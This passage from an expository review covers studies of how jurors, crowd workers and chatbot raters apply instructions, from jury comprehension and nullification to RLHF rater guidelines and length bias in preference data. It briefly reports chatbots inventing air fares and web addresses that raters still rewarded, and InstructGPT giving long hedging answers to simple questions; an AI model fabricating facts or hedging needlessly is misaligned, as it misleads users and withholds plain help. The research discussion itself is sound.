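| Students, all questions | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Jurors, all questions | 24.3 | 22.8 |
| Jurors who deliberated, all questions | 25.4 | 20.8 |
| Jurors, previous convictions | 44.5 | 36.3 |
| Jurors, intent | 36.6 | 35.1 |
| Jurors, reasonable doubt | 23.5 | 25.2 |

Students who heard no instructions got 29.3 percent wrong, so the old wording taught little and the new wording only slightly more. Of the gains in the table, only the one for previous convictions was statistically significant. Jurors who heard the new version of that instruction were also better at applying it to new cases. For intent, the researchers had added a sentence to correct a common belief that nobody can prove what was in another person's mind, but it made almost no difference.

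Clearer wording seems to have helped only the jurors who deliberated. Those who did not deliberate had an error rate, calculated from the averages, of about 23 percent with the old wording and 24 percent with the new. Severance and colleagues concluded that clear language and discussion work best together. But they gave only the deliberating juries a written copy of the instructions, so the copy may have produced the gain. A copy of the old wording apparently did not help, since jurors who had one did slightly worse than those who had only listened.

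The wording had no significant effect on verdicts overall. Among the courthouse jurors who deliberated, guilty votes fell from 22 to 8 percent with the new version, but each group had only 36 people, and members of the same jury influence one another.

In the late 1970s, seven American states prohibited written copies of the instructions in criminal trials. One worry was that copies would give better readers too much influence, but Severance and Loftus note that nobody had tested this. A later national survey found that juries received at least one copy in about 69 percent of state trials, and every juror received one in about a third. The Arizona recordings are good evidence that jurors use copies when they have them, but they cannot show how much the copies improved accuracy, because every juror had one.

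Plain instructions don't have to be short. Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, gave some of 411 mock jurors a basic warning about false memories and others a fuller one based on research. The fuller warning did more to change jurors' beliefs about memory and to help them apply those beliefs to the case. Helm argues that people need reasons to give up their common-sense views about memory, and that just stating the correct view doesn't provide any.

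### A hunter, a deer and the law of negligence

Jurors may understand every word of an instruction and still answer a different question from the one they were given. Leach, Leach and colleagues, in *Does the Way We Communicate the Ordinary Care Standard to Jurors*, asked 153 people at an American university to judge a hunter who fired at a deer as it jumped the fence between his land and his neighbour's. The bullet hit the neighbour in the leg. The hunter was negligent if he took less care than a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances, whether or not he meant to hurt anyone.

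Each participant read one of three instructions. The first stated only the general standard, the second added that greater danger calls for greater care, and the third also described guns as dangerous. The researchers had expected the fuller versions to help, but judgments in all three groups split roughly evenly between negligent and not negligent.

Leach and colleagues then read the reasons people gave. Forty-eight percent had applied the ordinary-care standard, 44 percent had not, and the rest gave no reason. Of the 67 people who had not applied it, 18 relied on the hunter's intentions. One wrote, "It was an accident." Another eight held him responsible only because the bullet was his. The researchers suggest that people find these two ideas more natural than negligence because both are much older and allow a yes-or-no answer.

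The 44 percent figure is probably too high. The researchers counted even slight deviations from the standard as failures, and they relied only on brief comments. Someone who calls a shooting an accident may mean that nobody was careless, which is a valid reason under negligence law. The third type of instruction may even have encouraged some of the answers counted as errors. In the Pennsylvania example that the researchers quote, a person carrying a loaded gun near others is liable if it goes off, even by accident, unless this was unavoidable. A juror who read that and blamed the hunter because the bullet was his would have been following the instruction fairly closely.

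### Juries that refuse to apply the law

Sometimes a jury understands the law, believes the defendant broke it, and acquits anyway. Lawyers call this *jury nullification*. Juries can do this because nobody can punish jurors for their verdict and, in many countries, the state cannot try an acquitted person again for the same offence. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn of unlawful assembly for holding a religious meeting. The judge punished the jurors for contempt, but a higher court ruled that he had no right to. American juries later acquitted people who had helped slaves escape. The US Supreme Court held in 1895 that jurors have no right to decide questions of law, but jurors kept the power to acquit.

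Defenders of nullification see it as a last protection against unjust laws. In Coyne's terms, they give jurors authority over the standard as well as the job of applying it. Brian Dickson, Canada's chief justice, gave the main objection in 1988, after juries had repeatedly acquitted a doctor who openly ran an illegal abortion clinic. He argued that if juries may ignore laws they dislike, one defendant can be acquitted and another convicted of the same act, depending on who is on the jury. A racist jury could use the same freedom to acquit a white man of murdering a black man.

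The psychologist Irwin Horowitz tested what juries would do if judges told them about this power. In an experiment published in 1985, 45 mock juries of six people each heard one of three cases: a murder, a drunk driver who had killed a pedestrian, or a nurse accused of a mercy killing. Some juries received standard instructions, and those given the most explicit version were told they could follow their conscience instead of the law. Juries with that permission were more lenient towards the nurse and harsher towards the driver. A larger experiment in 1988 found the same pattern, which weakened when the opposing lawyer argued against nullification.

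People usually cite Horowitz's results as a warning about telling juries they may judge by conscience. The results also suggest that ordinary instructions have some effect, because this permission would have changed nothing if jurors had already been judging entirely by conscience.

*Making legal sense* (Amietta, 2025) draws on interviews with 33 people who had served as jurors in the Argentine province of Córdoba, where eight citizens sit with three judges in the most serious murder and corruption cases. Most spoke of the law with respect, and they judged outcomes mainly by whether the court had followed the rules, even when they disliked the result. Julio, an IT specialist, sat in a murder trial that ended in an acquittal for lack of evidence. He thought the court had acted correctly, but the unsolved crime was "the thorn I'll always have in my flesh". Ana, who taught philosophy, was angry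 that some fellow jurors were unsure of the facts but voted guilty because they thought prison would do the defendant good. She wanted the judges to tell them that the constitution required an acquittal.

Ana's story is evidence for both sides, since the jurors she criticised had put their own standard first. Two other jurors said they had done the same in the trial of a police officer who had killed a teenager with a rubber bullet. Norma voted to acquit because she feared a conviction would make the police slow to help people like her. Carlos voted guilty partly so that the boy's poor family would receive compensation.

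The interviews cannot show how common either attitude is. People describing their own jury service have a reason to present themselves as fair, and these jurors had judges in the room. Julio never had to vote against his wishes, because the prosecutor asked for the acquittal and the judges told the jurors that no vote was needed, though he still handed in a four-page written verdict.

### How much is misunderstanding

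Misunderstandings made up 83 percent of the Arizona jurors' errors about the law, and resistance made up 17 percent. Diamond and colleagues classed an error as resistance if the juror openly defied the rule, kept making the same mistake after at least two corrections from other jurors without disputing them, or persisted after a clear answer from the judge. Their method would therefore have counted a juror who disliked a rule and quietly bent it as confused. For resistance to be the more common cause, about 40 percent of the apparent misunderstandings would have to be hidden resistance. That seems unlikely in disputes about car accidents, where few people have strong objections to the law. It would be more plausible in a mercy killing or rape trial, but the Arizona sample had no criminal cases.

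The count also leaves out jurors who never mentioned the law and simply voted for the side they preferred. The two causes overlap. A juror who thinks the hunter can't be at fault because he meant no harm has misunderstood negligence because of his own idea of fault. He isn't defying the judge, and he may be willing to change his mind if somebody points out the difference. That makes him easier to help than Norma, who knew what the judges wanted and voted the other way.

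Misunderstanding therefore probably explains most departures from instructions in ordinary civil cases, and it is the cause courts could do most to reduce. The Michigan jurors who asked the judge for help understood their instructions better than those who did not, although they may have been more conscientious to begin with. In Washington, judges nearly always answered such questions by telling the jury to reread the same instruction. A judge who explains the law in new words risks having the verdict overturned on appeal.

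## Crowd workers applying a dress code, a meal policy, a pet rule and a comment rule

Most juries report only a verdict, not which elements of the crime they found proved. A court could instead ask jurors about each element and work out the verdict itself. The two methods should give the same answer. But in Smith's experiment, people who answered questions about the elements usually found all of them in the unusual burglaries, while most jurors who had heard the definition acquitted.

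Companies that train software to enforce a rule can ask workers whether a comment breaks the forum's rules, or ask whether it contains obscene language and let a computer apply the rule. Developers face the same choice when they split a rubric for AI answers into single questions. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 8,000 pictures and comments, using four invented rules. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features.

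| Rule | Banned features |
|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meal policy | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet rule for a block of flats | A dog that is large, not well groomed, or appears aggressive |
| Comment rule for an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic; threats; obscene language |

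The features came from real policies of each kind. The researchers left out features that required specialist knowledge, such as allergens, or a guess about someone's intentions.

### One meal, two questions

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and lived in the United States or Canada. For each item, 20 people answered questions about its features without seeing the rule. Another 20 read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons by marking which of the three features were present. Nobody could work in both groups for the same rule.

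Suppose the item is a photo of frosted cereal with a few slices of strawberry. A worker in the feature group says whether the meal is high in sugar, whether it contains a lot of fried food, and whether it has less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. The researchers then apply the policy for her. If $f_i$ is 1 when she says that feature $i$ is present and 0 when she says it is not, her label is

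$$v = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)(1-f_3),$$

where $v = 1$ means a violation. In the formula for burglary, a single zero was enough for an acquittal. Here a single yes is enough for a violation.

Suppose 10 of the 20 workers call the cereal high in sugar and six say it has too little fruit, with two workers saying both. Then 14 workers have reported at least one of these features, so 70 percent of the labels record a violation, even though neither feature was reported by a majority. Workers in the rule group read the policy and decide whether the cereal breaks it. If they understand the words the same way as the first group and combine them correctly, about 14 of 20 should say that it does. If only 10 do, the gap is 20 percentage points.

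### Fewer violations under the rule

Gaps of roughly that size were typical for meals. Workers found fewer violations under all four rules when they judged the rule itself. The average drop was less than 8 points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

Balagopalan and colleagues also report the mean absolute difference, which averages the size of the gaps regardless of direction. It was about 10 points for clothes and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs. These figures are harder to interpret because chance can only raise them. If half of all workers would call a meal a violation under either question, two groups of 20 would still differ by about 12.5 points on average. The 10 points for clothes and comments may therefore include a lot of noise. For meals and dogs, the absolute difference is close to the average drop, so most of the change was towards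 fewer violations.

The researchers also tested each item separately. With 20 people in each group, the gap on an item that divides them must reach about seven people to be statistically significant. The labels differed significantly for 37.8 percent of meals, the highest of the four figures, and 3.5 percent of comments, the lowest. Chance alone can produce significant differences on up to 5 percent of items, so the figure for comments is no evidence that the question mattered for any particular comment. The small drop across all 2,000 comments was still significant.

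Clear cases leave little room for labels to differ between the two questions, since almost nobody would say that a suit and a buttoned shirt break the dress code. Balagopalan and colleagues called an item contested if at least 20 percent of its feature-based labels disagreed with the rest. Among contested meals, 63 percent received significantly different labels under the two questions. But for comments, the labels differed for 4.9 percent of the uncontested ones, more than the share for all comments, so they must have differed less often for contested comments.

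The researchers chose photos and comments that could arguably contain at least one banned feature, rather than a random sample, so the gaps would probably be smaller in an ordinary stream of school meals. They also released the jobs in batches, one condition after another, instead of assigning workers to conditions at random. Only 241 people supplied the 40,000 feature-based labels for meals, about 166 each, so one unusually strict worker could affect many items. But the drop appeared under all four rules and remained after the researchers adjusted for workers' age and gender, so it is unlikely to be an accident of recruitment.

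### Telling workers about the setting

Workers in the feature group did not know what their answers were for. An outfit can show a lot of skin for an office and very little for a night out, so the two groups may have had different situations in mind. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues gave a third group the same feature questions with some context, but still did not show them the rule or ask for a verdict. They asked these workers to consider whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", whether dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces", or whether comments were "respectful".

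The gap between feature-based labels and rule judgments remained under all four rules. For meals and dogs, which had shown the largest gaps, the context made no significant difference to the feature-based labels ($p = 0.22$ and $p = 0.08$). For comments, the context increased the share of items on which the feature and rule groups differed significantly, from about 4 to 10 percent. Under some rules, the two groups still gave significantly different labels to up to half of the contested items.

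Ignorance of the setting is therefore not the main explanation. But the third group does not rule out every effect of knowing the rule, because a worker who has been thinking about wholesome food still does not know that answering yes will get the meal banned. The phrase may also have made some workers stricter, which would have hidden any tendency for context to make them more lenient.

### Why people found fewer violations

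Balagopalan acknowledged in a university news article, MIT News' *Study* (2023), that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". The paper suggests that people gave items the benefit of the doubt because wrongly declaring a violation could harm someone, whereas wrongly calling a meal sugary is only a mistaken description. Let $p$ be a worker's confidence that the feature is present, and suppose that a false accusation is $c$ times as bad as a missed violation. The worker should then declare a violation only if

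$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold is one half if the two mistakes are equally bad, and three quarters if a false accusation is three times as bad. In the second case, a worker who is 60 percent sure the cereal counts as high in sugar would answer yes to the feature question and no to the rule question, without changing her mind about the cereal.

Reluctance to blame someone can affect whether people say that person broke a rule. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw told some people about Doreen, who drives at 60 miles per hour in a 55 zone because her speedometer is faulty, and gave others similar stories about baking, farming, chess and making a false statement. Only 56 percent agreed that the person in the story had broken the rules. In a later experiment, where people could say that the person "unintentionally broke the rules", 91 percent chose that answer over saying that no rule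 was broken. People had recognised the violation, but many were apparently unwilling to report it in words that sounded like criticism.

This result does not apply easily to the photos of meals. Turri and Blouw's effect depended on a detailed excuse. When they said only that a chess player had taken 45 seconds over a move and the limit was 30, nearly everyone agreed that he had broken the rules, even if they added, without details, that someone had tricked him about the limit. The meals and dogs came with no excuses. If fear of blaming people explained the gaps, they should also have been larger for clothes and comments, where there is an obvious person to blame, but those gaps were the smallest. The comparison is rough, because the features also differed in how vague they were, and banning a dog could leave its owner without a home.

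Another possibility is that workers interpret vague words according to the rule's purpose. A Labrador may be a large dog in general but not too large for a flat, and a bowl of fresh mango is high in sugar but isn't what a school wants to ban. People do take purpose into account when they apply rules. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes an experiment with a sign reading "no vehicles in the park", a standard example in legal theory. Some participants chose which of two things was the better example of a vehicle, others chose the worse violation of the sign, and others chose the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the wording of the rule and the intention behind it influenced the judgments of violation.

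The third group is some evidence against this explanation for meals and dogs, because those workers knew roughly what the rule was for and still answered much like the original feature group. But the context included no instruction to use that purpose to decide what "high" or "large" meant. Someone can keep the health of schoolchildren in mind and still correctly judge that mango has a high sugar content.

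Workers may also have ignored the list of features and judged for themselves whether a school should serve the meal. Raters who use their own standard should sometimes be stricter than the rule, for instance by rejecting salty processed meat that comes with plenty of vegetables. General leniency would only reduce the number of violations. The drop in violations looks more like leniency, but this is weak evidence because nearly every item arguably had a banned feature, so workers had few chances to reject an item that the rule clearly allowed.

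Part of the gap could come from the number of questions behind each verdict. The rule group's verdict came from one question, while the feature group answered three, and a mistaken yes to any of them produced a violation. If careless workers wrongly say yes to 5 percent of feature questions, an acceptable meal has a $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14 percent, chance of being labelled a violation. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the rule group also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. However, those workers marked the features after giving their verdict, and someone who had just approved a meal might have hesitated to call it high in sugar.

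Balagopalan and colleagues had some workers assess the features before giving a verdict, to test whether the order mattered, and found no significant difference in verdicts. They also found no significant difference when they asked whether items *complied* with the rule instead of whether they violated it, so the word "violation" does not seem to have caused the gap. These checks used only a sample of the items.

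The experiment makes some explanations less likely, but it cannot distinguish a worker who is afraid of condemning a meal unfairly from one who thinks the policy sets a higher threshold for "high" sugar than people usually do. Both would call the cereal sugary and let the school serve it. A numerical rule would help separate them. If the policy banned meals with more than 20 grams of sugar and every photo gave the amount, a worker could still be lenient but would have no vague word to interpret. The chess players' 30-second limit was such a rule, and people almost always applied it when they had no detailed excuse to consider. This suggests that vague wording matters more than a general reluctance to declare violations, though Turri and Blouw did not compare a vague rule with a precise one.

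### Which answers are correct

The feature answers were the opinions of crowd workers looking at photos, and no fact about the cereal determines how much sugar is "high". The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of disobedience. Smith could make a similar inference about burglary because the correct verdicts were clear, but nobody had established the right answers for the meals.

Balagopalan and colleagues treat the rule judgments as the correct labels for training software, since the aim is to reproduce how people judge violations. They argue that their workers were not obviously making errors, and that courts and officials often reach a decision first and give reasons later. That makes the rule judgments a reasonable target for a developer who wants to imitate people, but it does not show that they match what the school wrote, because many people can make the same mistake.

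If the school wants raters to stand in for it, the correct labels are those that match its own reading of the policy. A school that wants to keep anything doubtful off the menu might prefer the feature answers, while one that wants to ban only plainly unhealthy food might prefer the rule judgments. Where the two groups really differ, at least one has departed from what the school meant, but the difference alone is not enough to tell which.

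More detailed guidelines would not necessarily remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that under both kinds of guideline, the raters in Röttger's experiment judged whether a post was hateful, and they count this as a question about features. The raters agreed closely with each other when they had detailed criteria, but they might have flagged fewer posts if they had judged whether each one broke a platform's policy.

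### Models trained on each kind of label

Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models to predict violations from the feature-based labels and others from the rule judgments, then tested both on rule judgments of new items. Models trained on feature-based labels were less accurate under all four rules and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20 to 40 percent random noise to the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data.

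For comments, the researchers also compared the effect of changing the labels with the effect of using a larger model. With feature-based labels, replacing a small language model with a larger one raised accuracy by about 2 percent. Training the small model on rule judgments instead raised accuracy by about 5.5 percent. This comparison is only suggestive, because the results for comments varied considerably between training runs and the small model sometimes beat the larger one.

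The feature-trained models were at a disadvantage because the test scored them against the rule judgments. Someone who thought the feature answers were correct could score the models against those instead and conclude that the rule-trained models were too lenient. The practical problem remains whichever labels are correct. Developers often reuse labels collected for another purpose, and a forum that built its filter from answers about obscene language would remove comments that its own moderators would have allowed. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers disclose the questions that workers answered. They also suggest giving a feature-trained model some further training on rule judgments, which they had not yet tried.

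Using AI models as raters does not avoid the problem. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which some language models, like people, responded to both a rule's text and its purpose. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested AI judges on 57 rules for AI behaviour and found that they tended to judge a given rule broken less often when shown the whole set than when shown that rule alone. This differs from the crowd workers' leniency, because both versions asked about a violation, but it means that AI judges can also produce different labels depending on whether they check a whole policy at once or rule by rule.

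### Order and screen layout

Labels can also change when the definition and the questions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five versions of a task. In each version, three workers judged each of the same 3,000 Twitter posts for hate speech and for offensive language. All workers first read definitions and examples, and could look up the definitions at any time. The table gives the percentage of judgments that applied each label.

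| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8 | 51.6 |
| Two screens per post, hate speech first | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Two screens per post, offensive language first | 28.2 | 58.5 |
| All posts for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5 | 54.4 |
| All posts for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8 | 59.0 |

When people went through their posts twice, they applied each label less often when it came second, by 1.7 percentage points for hate speech and 4.6 for offensive language. When they answered both questions about one post before moving to the next, the hate speech label was 1.4 points less common when it came second, and order made almost no difference to the offensive language label. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point drop as clearly significant, but in a simple comparison of the two percentages it barely meets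 the usual threshold for significance. An earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and others found a much larger effect. People labelled 46.6 percent of posts as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 percent when it came second.

Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, also reports that people became slightly less likely to call a post hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. Fatigue may be one reason, and it could also explain the lower rates in the second pass. Kern and colleagues found that their models were worse at predicting offensive-language labels from the second pass, and suggest that tired workers may have labelled less carefully. Workers might also get used to ugly language, so that a post they would have flagged at the start seems mild after forty worse ones. A break would help with fatigue, but workers whose threshold has shifted may need to look at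 the examples again.

Fatigue could have contributed to the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found, since the rule group answered four questions per item instead of three and took longer. A fatigue effect of a few points might explain much of the gap for clothes and comments, but it is too small to explain a 15-to-20-point drop for meals and dogs.

Layout had only a modest effect on the models that Kern and colleagues trained. Across the five versions, balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on posts with and without the label, ranged from 68 to 70 percent for hate speech and from 77 to 80 percent for offensive language. Models did no better when the test labels came from the same layout as their training labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that developers most often put every label on one screen because it takes the fewest clicks. In their experiment, that layout produced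 the fewest hate speech labels and the fewest offensive language labels.

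## People choosing the better of two chatbot answers

Raters choosing between two chatbot answers have to account for accuracy, tone, safety and whatever else the developer cares about in a single choice, whereas a worker checking a meal against a school policy judges one item by one rule. Some developers give raters pages of definitions and priorities, while others ask little more than which answer is better.

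Companies do not always publish what they tell their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for language models, notes that OpenAI described its raters for InstructGPT in 2022 but gave no further information for GPT-4 and later work. Much of what outsiders know about raters' instructions therefore comes from two 2022 papers, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic.

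### Two companies' instructions in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label answers from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions. To screen candidates, the researchers had them flag sensitive text and rank answers that the researchers had already labelled. They looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own labels on both tasks, but this was not a strict cutoff.

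Successful candidates received training and detailed instructions, and could ask questions in a chat room. For each prompt, they saw between four and nine answers, scored each one from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked them all. A ranking of nine answers could produce up to 36 preference labels, one for each pair.

Labellers in the final evaluation of the model received instructions to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, with examples of each. A helpful answer was clear, addressed the question the user meant to ask, and was not "overly long or rambling". Truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness, but labellers could prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not risky, as medical advice would be. In borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would rather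 receive from a customer assistant, so they could apply their own standards when the rules did not settle the choice.

The priorities were different when the same company collected its training data. Labellers then put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness, and the reward model learned from their labels. Ranking a truthful answer above a more helpful but false one would have broken these earlier priorities but followed the later ones.

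Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* answer. The researchers largely let workers decide what "helpful", "honest" and "harmful" meant. They also chose which workers to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, rather than by whether their labels matched other people's.

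Anthropic told these workers that "lying isn't helpful" and linked to longer instructions with worked examples. One example was an answer that quoted an exact air fare from Dallas to Atlanta, which the model could not have known. Anthropic called this answer terrible and told workers never to reward such behaviour. It also warned them that the model often invented web addresses. Workers still often preferred answers containing addresses that did not work, although they could have checked them by clicking.

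The workers seem to have departed from a written rule here, but Bai and colleagues don't report how often they did so, and some of those answers may have been better in other ways. The workers may also have received a mixed message, because the longer instructions asked them to check specific factual claims even though the researchers write that they did not expect much fact-checking. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where pay per task encouraged people to work quickly.

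### What the agreement figures measure

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, to check whether people who had not helped train the model also liked its answers. Members of that group agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, so choosing labellers who matched the researchers did not make them unusually consistent with one another.

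Bai and colleagues compared their workers' choices with those of Anthropic's own researchers on about 320 examples and found about 63 percent agreement, which they call poor. If both labels are equally common and nobody declares a tie, chance agreement is 50 percent. Under those assumptions, 63 percent corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, and InstructGPT's 72.6 percent to 0.45.

The two figures compare different people, so the difference between them may not be due to OpenAI's detailed instructions. OpenAI's figure measures how well labellers agreed with each other, while Anthropic's measures how well workers agreed with the people who designed the task, which is closer to a measure of adherence. The prompts and answers also differed, and Bai and colleagues found that workers who discussed harder topics got lower agreement scores.

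*Safe RLHF* (2023) provides a fairer comparison. Crowd workers labelled answers from the same round of data collection in two ways. In one version they gave a single overall preference, and in the other they judged helpfulness and safety separately.

| People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT's screened labellers, with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT's unscreened labellers, with each other | 77.3% |
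| Anthropic's researchers, with its crowd workers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* workers, overall preference | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF* workers, helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* workers, safety only | 66.53% |

Workers agreed with each other and with the researchers more often when they judged one quality at a time. This supports Coyne's advice to collect a separate label for each aspect of an answer. Workers no longer had to weigh an answer's usefulness against its danger. With separate labels, the developer can set that balance during training, where others can see it.

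Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar change when they found one of their questions too vague. Their labellers had at first judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", which forced them to guess how someone would use the text. The team replaced this with questions about specific features of the answer, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

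### Rating "quality" without a definition

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked whether disagreement comes from the answers, the raters or the way researchers put the question. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible answers, from Anthropic's dataset, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. The raters were 33 people on a graduate computer science course, and two of them judged each conversation's pair of answers.

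Each rater did the task in two ways, at different times and with the items reshuffled. In the *rating* task, raters saw one answer and scored its quality from 1 to 5. In the *choice* task, they saw both answers and chose the better one or neither. If they chose one, they said whether it was a little or much better. Raters had an hour of training, with examples covering helpfulness, harmlessness and invented facts, but Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined so that raters would interpret it personally.

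Weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. Both values indicate moderate agreement, so the results do not support the common belief that choosing between two answers produces more reliable data than scoring each one separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev then converted each pair of ratings into a preference to compare the two tasks directly.

| Labels compared | Same preference | Same preference, or at least one label had none | Kappa |
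|---|---|---|---|
| Two people's choices | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| Two people's ratings, converted | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| One person's ratings and choices | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

The most surprising result, in the last row, is that a person's ratings and choices indicated the same preference only 60 percent of the time, hardly more often than two different people's choices agreed. Most of the mismatches were mild. In 28 percent of cases the person had a preference in one task and none in the other, which can easily happen when two answers both deserve a 4. In the remaining 12 percent the person favoured one answer when rating and the other when choosing.

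Raters with a fixed idea of quality should not reverse their judgements so often between rating single answers and choosing between two. But raters who have no definition of quality can take one from the task itself. Someone who sees a single answer may ask whether it would satisfy the user, while someone who sees two may decide on whatever difference stands out, such as an extra paragraph or a warmer opening. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing.

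Difficult items were not the main cause of disagreement. If they had been, the same items should have divided people in both tasks, but disagreement in one task had a correlation of only 0.2 with disagreement in the other. Combining all four labels for each item gave an agreement of 0.45, compared with 0.44 for choices alone.

Removing the items with the largest disagreements, about a tenth of the data, raised the weighted kappas to 0.70 or more. Dsouza and Kovatchev regard the remaining data as high quality, but the filter removed items because people disagreed on them, so agreement was bound to rise. The match between each person's ratings and choices rose only from 60 to 62 percent, and it should have risen much more if the filter had removed the unreliable judgments.

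This evidence does not show whether raters follow a detailed rubric, because these raters did not have one. There was also no second group that received a definition for comparison. The moderate kappas may come from the missing definition, answers of similar quality, or inexperienced raters. An experiment like Röttger's could separate the effect of the missing definition from the other two, though it would need correct labels to measure adherence.

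### The same rater on another occasion

Raters can also change their judgments when the task stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest in which 10 people, instructed to give an overall preference, judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer 68.0 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called that answer much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but preferences that change within three days are doubtful evidence of what people want.

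Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many raters have no settled preference to report. Psychologists have long known that survey respondents will answer questions they have no opinion about, and that people often form a preference only when asked for one. The evidence about chatbots comes from two public datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, raters scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100.

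Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where the same person had judged nearly identical material twice. In 20 percent of them, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, they identified three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. A person's ratings for such a pair were more than 15 points apart 29 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

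Their most striking example is a PRISM participant who said "Hello" to a chatbot on three occasions and rated the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100. They call this a *non-attitude*, meaning that the person had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one. However, PRISM participants rated up to four answers to each opening message side by side. Someone with consistent preferences might rate a plain greeting 100 next to three broken replies and 10 next to three charming ones.

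The explanations are less certain than the measurements. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned probable causes to the 44 PRISM cases where identical material had received clearly different ratings. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, but inferred this from the content and the scores, without asking the raters. They propose that developers repeat some items, reword others and vary the order, then exclude or give less weight to responses that fail these checks.

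In PluriHarms, excluding the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The difference could also come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out less consistent raters would produce better reward models.

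### What raters reward without being asked

Habits that many raters share, most familiarly judging answers by their length, create patterns in the ratings rather than the noise that inconsistent raters add. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for such patterns in 29,347 PRISM ratings by 1,396 people. Before using the chatbots, participants had said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety, but they had not been asked about length, formatting or refusals.

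Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same opening message and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how much the rating changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
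| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and reminders that the writer is an AI | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association. The typical answer was only 57 words long, so a longer one may have told people more, and the result doesn't prove that they liked padding. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether they were. Later in the conversations, when both answers came from the same model, the association with length was smaller, at 1.84 points, but still clear.

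Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings of other conversations. But participants who said they cared most about a quality did not reliably favour answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of it. They did favour models that *other* participants considered strong on that quality, so the mismatch may be due to poor text-based measures rather than poor self-knowledge.

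*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a weaker pattern when it compared chosen with rejected answers. Chosen answers were only slightly longer on average, and none of length, politeness or refusals separated the two groups well. The findings are compatible, because a modest tendency can show up clearly across thousands of ratings and still predict little about a single pair. When Chen and colleagues used their estimates to predict which of two later answers a person would prefer, they were right 54.8 percent of the time.

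PRISM participants were free to rate as they liked, so they broke no rule when they favoured longer answers. InstructGPT's evaluators had a rule against overly long answers, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report how closely the evaluators followed it. The researchers list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the finished model's faults, but the evaluators are only one possible cause.

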